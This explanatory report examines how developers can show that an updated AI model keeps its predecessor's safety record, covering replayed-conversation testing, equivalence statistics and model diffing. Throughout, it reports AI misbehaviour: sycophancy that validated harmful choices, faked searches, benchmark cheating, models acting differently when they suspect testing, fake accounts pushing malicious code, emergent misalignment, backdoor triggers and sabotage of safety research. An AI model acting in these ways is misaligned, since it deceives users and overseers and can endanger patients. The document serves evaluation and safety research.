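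The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Because the model was the same, any difference from its real replies had to come from the testing set-up, which caused most of the largest errors. If the set-up had matched deployment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering can fix this problem, but a developer should also test the old version in the same set-up and confirm that the results match its known record.

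The same model's misbehaviour also varied from week to week. For the typical category, it varied more while one version was in use than between one version and the next, although changes to the system prompt may account for some of this. Comparing the old version's March conversations with the new version's June ones would therefore mix a change in the model with a change in what people asked. Giving both versions the same conversations avoids this problem.

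The sample would miss patients who uploaded a scan or asked an embarrassing question in a temporary chat, because the researchers excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Conversations with a health assistant that looks up patient records would also be harder to replay, because the replay needs plausible simulated responses from the records system. Williams and colleagues tried this with programming work, asking a model to pick the real transcript from a pair. When the simulator had only basic information, the model picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original transcript, the code files and a store of past tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

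An outside body such as a hospital could run a rougher version without the developer's logs. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, had a mean error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would do better on a given measure 64% of the time.

The method predicts the model's conduct, and the same graders supply both the forecast and the result. If they overlook a kind of bad advice, it is missing from both, and the forecast still looks accurate. Nobody followed the users to see who was harmed. Similarly, a drug maker might show that a laboratory test predicts the level of a drug in the blood without showing whether patients recover. No published study appears to relate a general-purpose model's scores before release to later injuries. For health advice,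 such a study would probably need medical records as well as chat logs.

Building tests from past incidents narrows the gap a little. OpenAI reports that it turned failures of a long-running agent into tests, and that improving the model on those tests led to safer conduct in production. But an incident has to happen before anyone can build a test from it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also run the right kinds of test and leave out the attribute that matters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company gave ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o with new post-training. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy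 in GPT‑4o*. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item that credits Bloomberg, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and got them.

The update generally did well on tests with stored questions, including tests of behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday, and the restoration took about a day.

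Of the four premises, the one about choosing what to measure failed, as it did with Eprex, where no test covered the reaction that harmed patients. OpenAI had more warning than Johnson & Johnson, because its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but it had not turned either concern into a launch test. FDA's rule that an attribute should rank higher when its effect is unknown would have helped here, so the draft set puts agreement with mistaken users in tier 1. A health chatbot with this fault might congratulate a patient on stopping their blood pressure tablets.

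More specifically, the user trial was a weak check because it measured users' approval, which the model had been trained to win. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped cause the problem, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. A model trained this way should do well when judged by whether users like it, whatever else has changed. A developer therefore needs at least some tests that played no part in training.

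OpenAI's early assessment was that the shift came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing each change separately could not have revealed the combined effect. OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so even the developer misjudged the size of the change.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault because they were not working from a list of checks. A comparability exercise could also have people read matched answers from both versions, without knowing which is which, and describe any difference they notice. Searching real conversations for trouble can help too. OpenAI has used models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and these were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. This method would have been poor at finding sycophancy,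 though, since a flattered user is often pleased.

OpenAI noticed within days because the change was obvious and hundreds of millions of people were using the model. If the new version had endorsed patients' mistaken beliefs 3% more often, it might have caused no outcry.

### Models that suspect a test

Most conventional tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clue was often obvious, such as an exam-style question. In tests of scheming, the model's own written reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

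More recent models appear much more likely to consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in long tasks where an agent meets a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and false descriptions of the test's purpose moved its results in opposite directions.

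If the gap between tests and real use were the same in both versions, it would largely cancel out in a comparison. Hsu and Arnesen found that the gap varied between models and was largest in those whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example from two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark.

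| Share of runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The newer version does better whether or not the test is announced, but the improvement is twice as large when it is. If users never announce a test, the upper row is more relevant. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. It still shows that a developer cannot estimate the effect of test awareness on the old version and apply the same correction to the new one.

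Anthropic also looks for this effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, internal signs of treating the situation as a test were connected to a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema fairly objects that this does not show whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The direction matters because a version that acts more cautiously when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that takes more risks because it believes no real people are involved will look more dangerous than it is.

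As a remedy, cheema points to measuring evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. This measurement should be part of tier 1. The developer would run the emergency and dosing cases with and without cues that suggest a test, then compare how much the cues change each version's behaviour. If they change the new version's behaviour more, the developer should give less weight to its conventional test results and more to replayed conversations. Later models may come to recognise even replayed conversations as tests, since the reassuring 5.1% is for GPT-5.2 and a later model might notice cues that GPT-5.2 missed.

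Without such a measurement, people can interpret the same results in opposite ways. Järviniemi and colleagues studied an incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in the investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the targets were simulated. They recommend counting bad conduct as evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is unreal. This is a sensible default for a comparability exercise too.

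The grader may also become less sensitive from one version to the next. Graders often read a model's written reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems of about 6 minutes. If a new version fabricates facts as often as the old one but writes down less of its reasoning, the grader will record an improvement. ICH's warning about tests for host-cell proteins applies here too. A developer could plant known failures in transcripts from both versions and check that the grader finds them equally often.

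### Narrow training with broad effects

It would be unsafe for the health company in the example to run only medical tests after fine-tuning its model on medical text, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some called for AI to enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to people who were bored. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less often, but still much more often than the original.

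When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, training on the same code left the model's other behavior almost unchanged, so the code alone was not responsible for the earlier result. The usual explanation is that the first data set taught the model something general about what kind of assistant it was, while the second did not. A developer inspecting the two data sets might well judge them equally harmless or equally dangerous.

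Later work found the effect in more models and with more kinds of data. The version of Betley and colleagues' paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50%. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on subtly bad advice, including medical advice, and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A similar accident could happen to a health chatbot, for example if it were fine-tuned on old call-centre transcripts that nobody had checked for errors.

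If a model answers badly 20% of the time on unrelated subjects, a developer that collects 20 answers on those subjects has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad one. The comparison therefore needs a modest set of questions outside the intended subject, and the effort involved is too small to justify leaving them out.

Misalignment that appears only in some circumstances is much harder to find. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write flawed code only when a particular marker was present. Without the marker, fewer than 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, so it would have looked comparable to the original in almost any test. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more natural example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehaved in other ways,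 including trying to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. After ordinary safety training on chat-style questions, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

Given that result, if two versions match on health attributes in conversation, the developer has grounds to carry over the safety record from conversations, but hardly any to carry over a record for booking appointments or ordering prescriptions, even if the same model also does those tasks.

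### Comparing the two versions from the inside

Drug makers often check an important attribute by a second, different method. For an AI model, the obvious second method is model diffing, which compares the internal activity of two versions as they process the same text. Researchers commonly train a small auxiliary network to break this activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable subject or style. They then look for features that are stronger in one version than in the other. This might reveal a change before anyone knows which question to ask, whereas a behavioural test can find a fault only if some question brings it out.

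There is some evidence that this works. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), compared GPT-4o before and after the kind of training that Betley and colleagues used. One feature that had grown stronger was linked to morally dubious characters in the original training text. Artificially strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. In some mixtures of good and bad training data, the feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

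Model diffing has also exposed a weakness in behavioural results. Anthropic compared features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its alignment training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that many of the features that grew were connected with fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. Some of the good behaviour measured after training therefore seems to have depended on the model recognising the test. How much is uncertain, because suppressing a feature can also disrupt a model in other ways.

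Narrow fine-tuning often leaves especially clear traces in a model's internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, averaging the difference over the first few words of unrelated text. When they added that difference to the fine-tuned model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An automated investigator given this information identified the subject of the training far more reliably than one that could only chat with the model. But the traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as a commercial developer often would. The method may therefore work better on laboratory examples than on real updates.

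It can also report differences that do not exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), by many of the same researchers, found that a popular technique labelled some features as new in the fine-tuned version when they were present in both versions. The method used to train the auxiliary network caused the error, and a different training method largely removed it. A company that had used the earlier technique as a pass-or-fail test would have rejected versions because of these false differences.

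Two models from separate pretraining runs are harder to compare because their internal activity has no common layout. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted the technique to such pairs. Among other differences, they found a feature tied to Chinese government censorship in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that was absent from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. People already expected this difference and could confirm it by asking the models questions. The finding is better evidence that the method can detect large, distinctive differences than that it would detect a subtle one, such as a slightly greater readiness to agree with a patient.

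The method is also not fully independent of behavioural tests. A feature shows up only when the text contains something that activates it, so both methods can miss a trigger that no tester thinks of. The larger problem is that fine-tuning changes many features at once, and for most of them nobody can say whether a 10% increase affects patients. FDA had the same difficulty with the sugars on alglucosidase alfa.

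For now, a developer could reasonably use model diffing to flag possible problems. If a feature linked to deception or flattery grew stronger in the new version, the developer would write new test questions aimed at that feature and run them on both versions. A comparison that found nothing of concern would not justify dropping any of the behavioural tests, because researchers do not yet know how often model diffing misses a harmful change in a real update.

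## Statistical tests that two model versions behave alike

The third premise of the comparability argument is that the two versions' results are similar enough, and the developer has to decide whether they are after measuring both. Suppose the health company gives each version of its chatbot 1,000 emergency cases. The old version misses 10 and the new one misses 14. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the company can truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But the same data are compatible with anything from a drop of half a percentage point in the miss rate to a rise of 1.4 points, and a rise that large would more than double the old rate of 1%.

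A significance test assumes that the two versions behave the same and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. Small samples rarely do, so a company that wants to find no difference could get that result by testing less. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, describe such a test as determining whether two sets of generated text "are equivalent", but it can at most show that they differ.

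Very large samples cause the opposite problem. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model a question about the statistician R. A. Fisher in two trivially different wordings, 168,700 times each. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to one wording and 94.8% to the other. The test rejects equality with near certainty, although most people would consider the two questions the same. A developer with enough traffic would likewise find a statistically significant difference after almost any update, however harmless.

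The developer needs to show that any difference between the two versions is smaller than the equivalence margin, an amount it declared acceptable in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a model stored at lower precision was as good as the original and found that none stated a margin. Singh also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons of this kind. In about 71% of them, the data could show neither that the scores differed nor that they were within 2 points of each other.

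### Equivalence and non-inferiority

The standard way to show equivalence is to run two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST. Let d be the new version's failure rate minus the old one's, and m the margin. The developer starts from the assumption that the versions differ too much, which can happen in two ways:

- d ≤ −m (the new version fails much less often)
- d ≥ +m (the new version fails much more often)

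If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that d lies between −m and +m. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for d to fall entirely within the margin. The drug-exposure trial of CMAB007 used the same rule, with limits of 80–125%. In the example of the 1,000 emergencies, the 90% interval runs from −0.4 to +1.2 points, so the new version would fail with a margin of 0.2 points, or even 1 point. Under this test, having too little data makes the new version more likely to fail, because the interval is wider.

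A non-inferiority test drops the first of the two assumptions. The developer only has to reject d ≥ +m, which shows that the new version, if it is worse at all, is worse by less than the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this test for a new prediction model that may be cheaper or simpler than the one it replaces.

Non-inferiority seems the natural choice for harms such as missed emergencies, where a decrease is welcome. The developer should test refusals and false alarms for equivalence, because a large change in either direction matters. For example, a new version may miss far fewer emergencies because it sends everyone to hospital. A large fall in failures also calls into question whether the old version's safety record still applies to the new one, as with Q5E's footnote on improved drugs.

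### How many trials it takes

If the two versions really have the same failure rate p, and the developer wants a 90% chance of passing, each version needs about this many independent trials:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.645)² / m²

A bell curve has 5% of its area beyond 1.645 standard errors on one side. The first 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each test. The second comes from the 10% chance of failing by bad luck, which splits into 5% on each side. For non-inferiority, the full 10% is on one side, so the second number falls to 1.282.

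| True failure rate | Margin | Trials per version, equivalence | Trials per version, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 percentage points | 54,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 22 million | 17 million |

The test in the first row is feasible for a large developer if a model does the grading. The second is much harder, even though its margin would let the rate of harm nearly double. Each version would produce only about 22 harmful cases, and if the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, those cases would be mixed in with more than 200 false alarms. OpenAI's study covered only about 1.3 million replayed conversations.

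These figures also assume that the two versions fail at exactly the same rate. If the new version's true failure rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, it would still be well within the margin, but the developer would need about 178,000 trials per version for a 90% chance of showing that it is.

The test also assumes that trials are independent, which is hard to meet. A developer might write ten variations of each emergency to reach its target quickly, but a model that misses one variation will probably miss others. If results within each set of ten had a correlation of 0.5, the developer would need about 295,000 trials to get as much information as from the 54,000 independent ones.

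Giving both versions the same cases can save a great deal. The requirement then depends on how often the versions get different results on a case, rather than on how often they fail:

n = (share of cases with different results) × (1.645 + 1.645)² / m²

If two versions each failed on a random 1% of cases, they would differ on nearly 2%, and the test would again need 54,000 cases. If they mostly failed on the same cases and differed on only 0.5%, about 13,500 would be enough. Singh found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed on public benchmarks to about a quarter, because the compressed models gave the same result as the originals on most questions.

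However, the required sample sizes in Singh's tables are too low. The formula behind them gives the developer an 80% chance of passing each of the two tests, but the developer has to pass both, and the chance of that is only about 60% when the versions are truly equal. Reaching the intended 80% takes around 39% more questions, so an evaluation for which Singh calculates 2,730 questions would need about 3,800.

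### Who sets the margin

Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of trials needed, so a developer has a financial reason to prefer a wide margin. The choice of margin can also decide whether two models pass as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs by prediction error and found five pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 and all ten with a margin of 0.03.

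Researchers have justified their margins in several ways.

| Study | Margin | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) | 3 points on a 100-point quality scale | About 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and less than human raters typically disagree |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) | 5 percentage points | Much smaller than the gap of 30–48 points between the better and worse groups of models |
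| *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean | 10 percentage points | Matches the tolerance used to sort the puzzles by difficulty |

These are reasonable grounds for comparing scores, but none of them refers to harm. With a margin of 10 points, *NOLLI* could call models equivalent in the two languages even where a significance test found gaps of up to 4.8 points. That is sensible for puzzles, but a gap of 4.8 points in missed emergencies would be disastrous. Like the drug ranges, a margin based on how much the scores vary is also wider for an erratic model.

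To set the margin for a safety attribute, the developer should start from the number of people affected. If a health chatbot gets 100,000 questions about emergencies a month, a margin of 0.2 percentage points allows up to 200 more missed emergencies a month. Whether that is acceptable is a question for clinicians and health regulators, and a developer's statisticians have no special authority to answer it. Drug makers mostly do not choose their own limits for exposure trials, because regulators apply a standard range of 80–125%. No regulator appears to have set a comparable limit for any behavioural attribute of a general-purpose model.

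A developer could fix its equivalence margin before testing, as a drug maker does in a comparability protocol. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired results and a margin of 5 points chosen beforehand, and found GPT-5.3-chat with some added software equivalent to GPT-5.2. That pass was informative because the same test failed the best set-up with GPT-4.1, which would have needed a margin of 12 points.

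A developer can also report the smallest margin its data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the 1,000 emergencies, that margin would be 1.2 points. A hospital could then apply its own limit, but someone would still have to decide whether 1.2 points was acceptable.

### Equal scores with different failures

Two versions can have average scores within a narrow margin and still get different cases wrong. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model's score was identical to the original's, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed. Across all the comparisons, the median share of questions whose result changed was 12%, about five times the median change in score. These models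 had only been compressed, which is on the lowest rung of the ladder of changes.

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips matter for safety because people adapt to a model's known failures. A clinic that knows its chatbot miscalculates children's doses may have a pharmacist check them. If a new version gets children's doses right but makes the same number of mistakes on kidney patients' doses instead, its score is unchanged, but more patients are at risk because nobody is checking the kidney patients' doses.

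Some flips are noise, because a model whose output is partly random may miss an emergency on one run and catch it on the next. Critics of the levothyroxine analysis raised the same problem. A developer can measure this noise by running the old version twice on every case. If the old version's two runs differ on 3% of cases, and the old and new versions differ on 4%, the update probably accounts for only a small part of the 4%.

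The scoring must also stay fixed. Singh rescored the same output from one model, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

For the most serious attributes, the developer could limit negative flips directly. If the old version handles 300 representative emergencies correctly and the new one also handles all 300, the rate of new failures in such cases is below 1% with 95% confidence. This small, inexpensive test would catch new failures that a comparison of averages would miss because the new version had fixed as many old ones.

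### Tests of whether two models differ at all

A stricter approach compares everything the two versions write. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who want to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts, several times each, to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model. A program then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same piece of text in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the two models differ.

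With about ten answers to each of 20–25 prompts, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting compression and similar changes. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. Some differed more from the original than a different model would have. A dishonest provider might recognise an audit and send those requests to the real model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

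This kind of test suits a change that should not affect the model's behavior, such as a move to new chips, and it would help a business that suspects its provider of an unannounced update. It is no use for judging an intended improvement, because every useful update changes the model and so would fail, given enough samples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original's. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the difference more than half the time.

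Passing such a test is also weak evidence, because it may only mean that the sample was small. Acharyya and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. They first measure how much a model's answers vary across rewordings that a user considers equivalent, then report a difference only if it exceeds that range. A developer could use the same idea to find how large a difference between versions must be to exceed the effect of a trivial change, such as a misplaced full stop.

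### DISCERN

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, September 2026) proposes a method called DISCERN that accepts useful updates and needs far fewer expert judgements. If both versions make the same decision about a case, they are both right or both wrong, so the case cannot contribute to the difference between their error rates. Only disagreements can contribute, and a computer can find them without being given the right answer.

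Let A be 1 when the two versions disagree on a case and 0 when they agree, and let D be the new version's error on that case minus the old version's. The average difference in error is E[D × A], and its absolute value cannot exceed ρ, the share of cases on which the versions disagree.

The method has two stages:

1. The developer runs both versions on the same traffic and counts disagreements. If the disagreement rate is reliably below the margin, the new version cannot be worse by more than the margin, and nobody has to judge a single answer.
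2. If there are too many disagreements for that, experts judge a random sample of them. Should they judge one in four, each judgement counts four times. The developer continues until it can show either that the new version is worse by less than the margin, which is a non-inferiority result, or that it is worse at all.

For the health chatbot, a program could record whether each answer tells the patient to get urgent help. If the versions disagreed on 1% of 100,000 questions, clinicians would have to read at most 1,000 pairs of answers. In theory, the number of judgements falls by a factor of about 1/ρ, where ρ is the disagreement rate, so a 5% rate gives a twentyfold reduction. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of the harmless updates that the method could certify at a margin of 1 point needed no judgements. Harmless updates with more disagreement than that margin needed a median of 327 judgements,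 compared with 2,906 for a method that judged every case.

The tests covered 785 pairs of models. The method flagged 98.6% of the updates in the main set that worsened the error rate by at least 2 points, and it flagged no update that was truly no worse. But 715 of the pairs were simple classifiers, and the other 70 were small language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label reviews or news stories. Some pairs of language models disagreed on as many as 31% of cases, so the first stage would probably save less work for a general-purpose model than the headline figure suggests.

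A developer can check DISCERN's results continuously and stop as soon as they are conclusive. This would make an ordinary statistical test invalid, because a developer that keeps looking will eventually see a favorable result by chance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated this by recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every five cases. This procedure wrongly passed 33% of updates that were exactly at the acceptance limit, instead of the intended 5%. DISCERN uses wider intervals that remain valid however often the developer looks.

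The guarantee depends on how the developer chooses which disagreements to judge. The developer can use another model to pick out suspicious ones, as long as every disagreement has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. But the guarantee does not hold if the developer picks cases because the outcome already looked bad, for example after a user complained. Incident reports make up much of the old version's safety record, but they are selected in this way, so they cannot serve as the judgements in this comparison.

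DISCERN also tests for a change in the average, so it detects no regression if the new version fixes 50 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones. A developer can reduce this problem by testing groups such as children and kidney patients separately, provided it knows which groups matter. The method requires answers that a program can classify as the same decision or different ones. Balachandran does not claim that the method works for open-ended conversation in which another model judges the quality of the replies.

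### Declared change envelopes

A developer that wants to carry over a safety record may care more about where the new version has changed than about whether it is better on average. Usama and Qadir published a method for checking this in November 2026. Before training, the developer defines a "declared change envelope", the inputs on which it intends to change the model's behaviour, such as medical questions. It publishes a digital fingerprint of this definition so that it cannot redraw the envelope later. After training, the developer runs both versions on real traffic and counts how many decisions outside the envelope have changed. The rate of such changes is the update's leakage.

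The developer passes if it can show, with a 5% risk of error, that leakage is below a set limit. Any change outside the region counts as leakage, even an improvement, so nobody has to judge the answers. The paper shows why a limit on all changes would not work, using an update that altered 23.7% of decisions in a region that made up 8.9% of the traffic. Even with no leakage, this update would have changed 2.1% of all decisions and failed a 2% limit.

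Usama and Qadir connect the method with FDA's predetermined change control plans and the similar provision in the EU's AI Act. Neither has an established way to show that a language model changed only where the developer said it would.

To see whether real updates could pass, they fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most of the test traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. One update trained the models on medical questions, another trained them on legal questions, and a third taught them a company rule to file science and technology news under business.

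The medical, legal and news updates mostly changed decisions outside the declared region, with only about 7–36% of the changed decisions inside it. In the two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the medical and legal updates switched 7–13% of decisions outside the region between right and wrong, but accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points, so a developer looking only at average scores would have seen almost none of this change.

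The leakage arises partly because fine-tuning changes decisions on which the old model was nearly undecided, whatever their subject. The news update also made the models more inclined to answer C to everything, because "Business" was always option C in the training questions. Shuffling the options reduced leakage in Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%, which was still far too high to pass.

A training penalty that they call anchoring did work. While the model learns the new task, the developer also shows it ordinary questions in the format used in deployment and penalises it for moving away from the old version's answers. The table gives leakage with and without a moderate penalty.

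| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary updates in the table could pass with a limit of 5%. With anchoring, and a stronger penalty for some of them, all six passed after 200–1,750 questions. They passed again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on questions held back until the end. The anchored updates mostly kept their intended changes, except for the medical update to Qwen, where the anchored versions gained 1.5–2.2 points of accuracy on medical questions and the ordinary version gained 2.8. Models from a third family, Mistral, mostly failed to pass even with anchoring.

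### Open-ended conversation

Multiple-choice questions are a favourable case because each answer is a single letter. Usama and Qadir also gave the models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and had a larger model judge whether the substance of each reply had changed.

They first compared each old model with itself, changing only how many requests the computer processed together. This re-batching alters the rounding slightly, as a change of chips does, and the effect grows over a long reply. It changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's replies and 11% of Llama's. Ordinary updates changed 40–51% of replies, and anchored ones changed 23–40%. Neither the updates nor the unchanged models could pass with a limit of 5% or even 10%.

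The researchers did not check the judging model against people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even with a better judge, a model that does not reliably give the same reply to the same prompt cannot serve as a fixed standard for its successor. Making the computation reproducible regardless of batching would remove this source of noise. Another option is to compare only the decisions that matter in each reply. For example, two replies about chest pain may differ in every sentence but both tell the patient to call an ambulance.

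The second approach seems better suited to safety, since a health company has no reason to preserve the old version's exact advice on sleep hygiene. But it brings back the problem of choosing attributes, because the company can show that a decision has stayed the same only if it thought to define that decision.

### What unchanged decisions say about safety

A certificate with a limit of 5% also limits any rise in the rate of bad decisions outside the region, which follows from Balachandran's observation about disagreements. If at most 5% of decisions there have changed, that rate can have risen by at most 5 percentage points. A rate of 1% could still have risen to 6%.

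The danger could also be concentrated in a small group of questions. If 1% of questions concern emergencies, an update could change the decision on every one of them and stay well below the limit. One of Usama and Qadir's anchored updates, meant to alter 400 facts, leaked only 5.3% overall in Qwen but changed about 90% of decisions about closely related facts. They recommend certifying important groups of inputs separately, so the health company would need a certificate just for emergencies.

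The limit cannot currently be set much lower. Even on multiple-choice questions, re-batching changed 0.4–1.2% of the old models' decisions, so an identical model would fail a limit far below 1%. The certificate therefore provides almost no direct evidence about harms that occur once in a million conversations.

The result also applies only to the kind of traffic sampled. If few of the sampled users were trying to trick the model, the result is weak evidence of how it responds to those who are. On 720 unsafe requests, the medical update changed 1.4–2.1% of refusal decisions, compared with 0.3–1.0% from re-batching alone, and anchoring made no measurable difference.

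The health company has a more basic difficulty. It is fine-tuning its chatbot on new medical guidance, and nearly all the questions the chatbot gets are medical. If the company declared all medical questions as the region, a certificate about the rest would be close to worthless. The company would have to declare a narrower region, such as questions about the conditions whose guidance had changed, and then show that advice on everything else had stayed the same. Inside that region, the old record would not carry over on these grounds, and it would need new evidence that the changed advice was safe.

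Usama and Qadir warn that a "certified" version is not necessarily safe. If the old version gave dangerous advice about a drug combination, a new version that gives the same advice passes. This is acceptable for carrying over a safety record only if somebody noticed the old version's mistakes, so that the record already reflects them.

### Guarantees made before the update

All these methods test an update after training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to guarantee the result beforehand. They calculate a range for each of the model's weights such that any combination of values within the ranges meets a stated requirement, for example at least 90% accuracy on an existing task. The developer can then train the model on anything and move any weight that ends up outside its range back to the nearest permitted value.

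To find the ranges, they calculate layer by layer the worst output that any permitted weights could produce. This takes at most about four times the computation of running the model normally. The requirement has to hold for future inputs as well as the test set, so they add an allowance for chance. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take roughly 375,000 cases.

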